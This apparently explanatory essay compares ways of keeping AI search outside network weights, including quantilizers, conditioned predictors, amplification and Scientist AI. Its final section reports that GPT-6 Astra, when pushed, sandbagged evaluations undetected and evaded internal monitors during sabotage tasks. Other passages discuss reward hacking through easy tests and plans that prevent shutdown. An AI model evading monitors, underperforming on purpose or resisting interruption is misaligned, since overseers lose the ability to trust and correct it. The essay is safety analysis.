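Suppose a delivery company has a program draw 1,000 schedules from a predictor and keep the cheapest one that meets the legal limits on drivers' hours. The objective is a few lines of code, so a reader can see that it ignores, for example, road safety. The company can reduce the selection from about 10 bits to 3 by drawing eight schedules instead of 1,000. It can also search the 999 rejected schedules for warning signs, such as frequent proposals to falsify drivers' logs. If the company instead distilled this process into a network, it would have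 only the finished schedule to examine.

These benefits shrink if the selector is a reward model, because the objective is then hidden in the weights of another network. The code also doesn't show how the predictor arrived at its proposals, and running a search outside the predictor doesn't rule out another search inside it.

### Prompting a predictor for better work

A careful prompt can replace part of the external selection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what would be recorded by "cameras", the paper's term for the process that collects text from the world. A prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what kind of world would contain that text and how the text would continue. To get research done, someone could describe skilled researchers starting a project and have the model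 predict their results a year later.

Prompting a model for work that people are unlikely to produce is dangerous, because the model may then predict what an AI, possibly one with harmful aims, would write. Suppose AIs wrote one in 100 texts of a certain kind. If the prompt implies a quality that half of the AI texts and a tenth of the human texts reach, the chance that the author is an AI is about 5 per cent. If it implies a quality that a tenth of the AI texts but only one in 100,000 human texts reach, the chance is 99 per cent.

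External selection can have the same effect, since keeping only the best samples also conditions on quality. With the second set of numbers, a selector that accepted only work of that quality would mostly pick imitations of an AI, even if the prompt never mentioned one.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking a model for more than it can do, and suggest describing worlds without powerful AIs. They claim only that the approach works for human-level and slightly superhuman abilities. Its upper limit is roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve in five years under perfect conditions. They hope this will be enough to help align later, more capable models.

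A prediction can also influence the event it predicts. If investors act on a forecast that a share price will fall, their selling may make it fall. A model that took this into account could become more accurate by choosing self-fulfilling forecasts.

Even this approach leaves some optimization inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a competent predictor has to select which parts of the world to model closely, which makes it a learned optimizer "in some capacity". They expect it to be easier to align than other learned optimizers because accurate prediction is a simple objective.

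### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer to limit the damage when an objective leaves out something important. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the probabilities in γ.

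The limit on harm follows directly. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under γ, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. All other actions get probability zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and c(a) is the harm the action causes, which is never negative, then

Σₐ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ γ(a)·c(a).

If a person would cause a disaster in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent of that person's actions would do so in at most one out of 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but the strongest possible search might pick the rotten one every time.

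Picking from the top 1 per cent gives about 6.6 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the limit on expected harm. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. But the quantilizer selects slightly better outputs under the same limit. If expected harm may rise at most a hundredfold, the best of 100 samples is at percentile 99.0 on average, while a random pick from the top 1 per cent averages percentile 99.5. Sriraman and Block's method picks at random from a fixed top share of the samples, so it is in effect an approximate quantilizer.

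The choice of q involves a trade-off between the stated score and hidden harm, which *When to use quantilization* analyzes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary actions cause hidden harm of 0.01 on average, in the same units:

| Top fraction q | Average score | Limit on average hidden harm | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
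| 3% | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

In this example, selecting much more strictly than the top 3 per cent still raises the score but lowers the result the theorem can guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half of a person's actions do great hidden good and the other half do equally great hidden harm, so they balance out on average. A quantilizer might discard all the good actions and keep the harmful ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation has a guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions.

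MIRI also acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a series of decisions can weaken the guarantee in a similar way. If a program picks each of 20 steps from the top tenth of the options, a particular sequence can become up to 10^20 times as likely as under γ. A disaster that depends on the whole sequence may then no longer be rare. Picking from the top tenth of complete plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but provides only 3.3 bits of selection for the entire plan. Step-by-step selection makes an outside search efficient, but it also removes most of the quantilizer's protection.

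A network that imitates people is a natural choice for the base distribution, but it will be uncertain about what people would do in unfamiliar situations. It might give a probability of one in 1,000 to something that no person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from an imitator. In the example above, the KL divergence from the imitator would be only about 10 bits if the system always took that action, whereas the divergence from a real person would be infinite.

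The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a low probability if any plausible model of the person does. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. The paper acknowledges that this continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

### Supervising steps and amplifying people

Developers can also have people or trusted models judge each step of the work. If developers use the judgments only to select steps, the weights don't change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a variant that trains the model but restricts what it can learn from later results.

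Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write easy tests, because the final reward also reinforces the earlier step. In myopic training with approval feedback, an overseer scores the tests as soon as the model has written them, and later results don't change that score. The model gains nothing from writing easy tests unless the overseer approves of them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) showed that this can prevent multi-step reward hacking.

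The overseer's judgment then limits what the model can learn. A model can still exploit an error in how the overseer scores a single step, and the overseer will approve a brilliant step only if they can recognize its value in advance.

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is an attempt to raise this limit. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving these to copies of a model. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved model in the next round. Suppose the first model can do an hour of human work, and the person spends an hour on each question and consults the model ten times. Each answer in the first round then represents 11 hours of work. After six rounds with perfect training, each answer represents 1,111,111 hours, more than 500 years of full-time work.

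The person still spends only an hour on each question, because training compresses the earlier work. Without this training, called distillation, a single answer in the sixth round would take more than a million pieces of work. Amplification therefore depends on distillation, which has to preserve the person's intentions as well as the skill. An unwanted tendency missed in one round would affect all ten consultations in the next.

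### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts instead of acting. Its world model generates theories to explain observations, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is right. If three theories have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and they imply that a drug works with probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent respectively, the system should report 62 per cent.

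Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can cause a loss of control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could affect the world only through the probabilities it reports. Given the world model, every question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have. A real network would only approximate this, but Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

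The system could also act as a guardrail for other AIs. When another AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This is external selection with a learned verifier. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

Scientist AI is meant to keep out goals, but it would still put some computation in the weights. The plan is to train the inference machine partly on examples generated by the world model, so that the network would learn to directly answer questions that would otherwise require a long comparison of theories.

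Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still add a goal from outside. A program could repeatedly query the model for what an agent would do to achieve that goal, carry out the answer and feed back the result. They propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail against this as well, but add that technical measures need support from laws and international agreements.

### A strong search for a bad objective

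The same risk exists with any predictor, because a search program can pursue a harmful objective even if the network it uses has none of its own. MIRI gives the example of a system instructed to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its objective doesn't count the damage. Having the objective in writing helps only if someone notices what it leaves out. A stronger search is also more likely to find actions that score well for the wrong reasons, just as best-of-n can overoptimize a flawed reward model.

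Defenders of outside search can reply that such mistakes are easier to correct. A developer can stop the program, change the objective and start again with the same predictor. If the objective were in the weights, the developer would have to find it and then train it away without damaging the network's other abilities.

This reply is strongest when people read an answer before anyone acts on it. If the program carries out its plans automatically, a strong enough search may select plans that prevent people from stopping the program, because an interrupted plan scores lower. This can happen even if the predictor has no wish to survive.

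Limiting the search makes it less dangerous but also less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that a general limit on the amount of optimization probably wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would weaken an agent's planning even where strong planning does no harm. The paper is more favorable to limiting how far ahead training rewards a model for planning, since this needn't weaken performance on shorter tasks.

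### Why developers distil the search

Best-of-n takes about n times as much compute per answer as a single sample, whereas distillation uses most of its compute only once. In the earlier example of perfect imitation, five rounds of best-of-4 used 200,000 samples and made one sample as good as the best of 1,024. Answering a question with best-of-1,024 takes 1,023 extra samples, so distillation would save as many samples as it used after about 200 questions. Even if the training itself took as much compute as another 10 million samples, distillation would make up for it after about 10,000 questions, which a service answering a million questions a day would reach in about 15 minutes.

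Real distillation is less efficient, but a company can improve the results further by adding an outside search to the distilled model. A competitor that refused to distil would pay more for the same quality. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition already pushes companies towards more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve this.

Defenders can reply that the extra computation is worthwhile for a few important decisions, where a serious mistake would cost far more than 1,000 samples. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a similar trade-off. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It is unclear whether companies will accept it when customers want cheap answers.

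### Can a frozen predictor go far beyond people?

Some researchers doubt that this strategy could produce very capable systems, however much compute it used. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system can't go far beyond people unless training changes its network based on the consequences of its actions. A scientist who works on a problem for a year forms new concepts and uses them in later attempts. A frozen predictor given the same prompt each time, by contrast, draws its thousandth attempt from the same distribution as its first. If the solution depends on a concept that nobody has written about, the predictor may be far too unlikely to produce it for any selector to find it.

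AlphaProof gives this argument some support, since each of its olympiad solutions in 2024 took days of extra training on variants of the problem. But a system can also accumulate knowledge outside its weights. A program could save every intermediate result that Lean accepts and include the useful ones in later prompts, much as human science accumulates in writing. If a checker can reliably judge single steps, such a search could produce results far from anything the predictor would write in one attempt. In most fields no such checker exists, so Byrnes's argument is more convincing there than in formal mathematics.

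Another reply is that we may not need systems far beyond human ability. Hubinger and colleagues want only enough capability to help make the next models safe. *When to use quantilization* describes the theoretical safety of imitation as somewhat reassuring, but acknowledges that proposals based on it can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence", which reasons faster than people but no better.

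### What developers do now

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to search. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches these models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The tendency to search is therefore in the weights, but much of the search appears in the chain of thought, where people and other models can read it.

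This preserves some of the benefit of an outside search if the text shows what the model will do. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

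OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

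The worst results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and the company found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

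OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to leave it out of the text and still act on it. Keeping to this policy has proved difficult, and *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes incidents in which OpenAI graded chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI found little cause for concern in these incidents, but expects that enough grading of this kind would make monitoring less reliable. Redwood Research mostly agrees with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

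Even without grading, some reasoning can move out of the text to save computation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes tokens through the same block of layers several times without writing out the intermediate results. In some studies, such networks matched standard ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

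OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning remains legible. Pachocki expects that monitoring could become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

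No leading developer appears to keep its strongest search outside the weights. AlphaProof and NVIDIA's olympiad system ran large searches in ordinary programs with explicit rules for accepting a proof, but their developers had also trained the networks on selected outputs. OpenAI can read much of Astra's search in the chain of thought, but it can't change the search's objective by editing a line of code.
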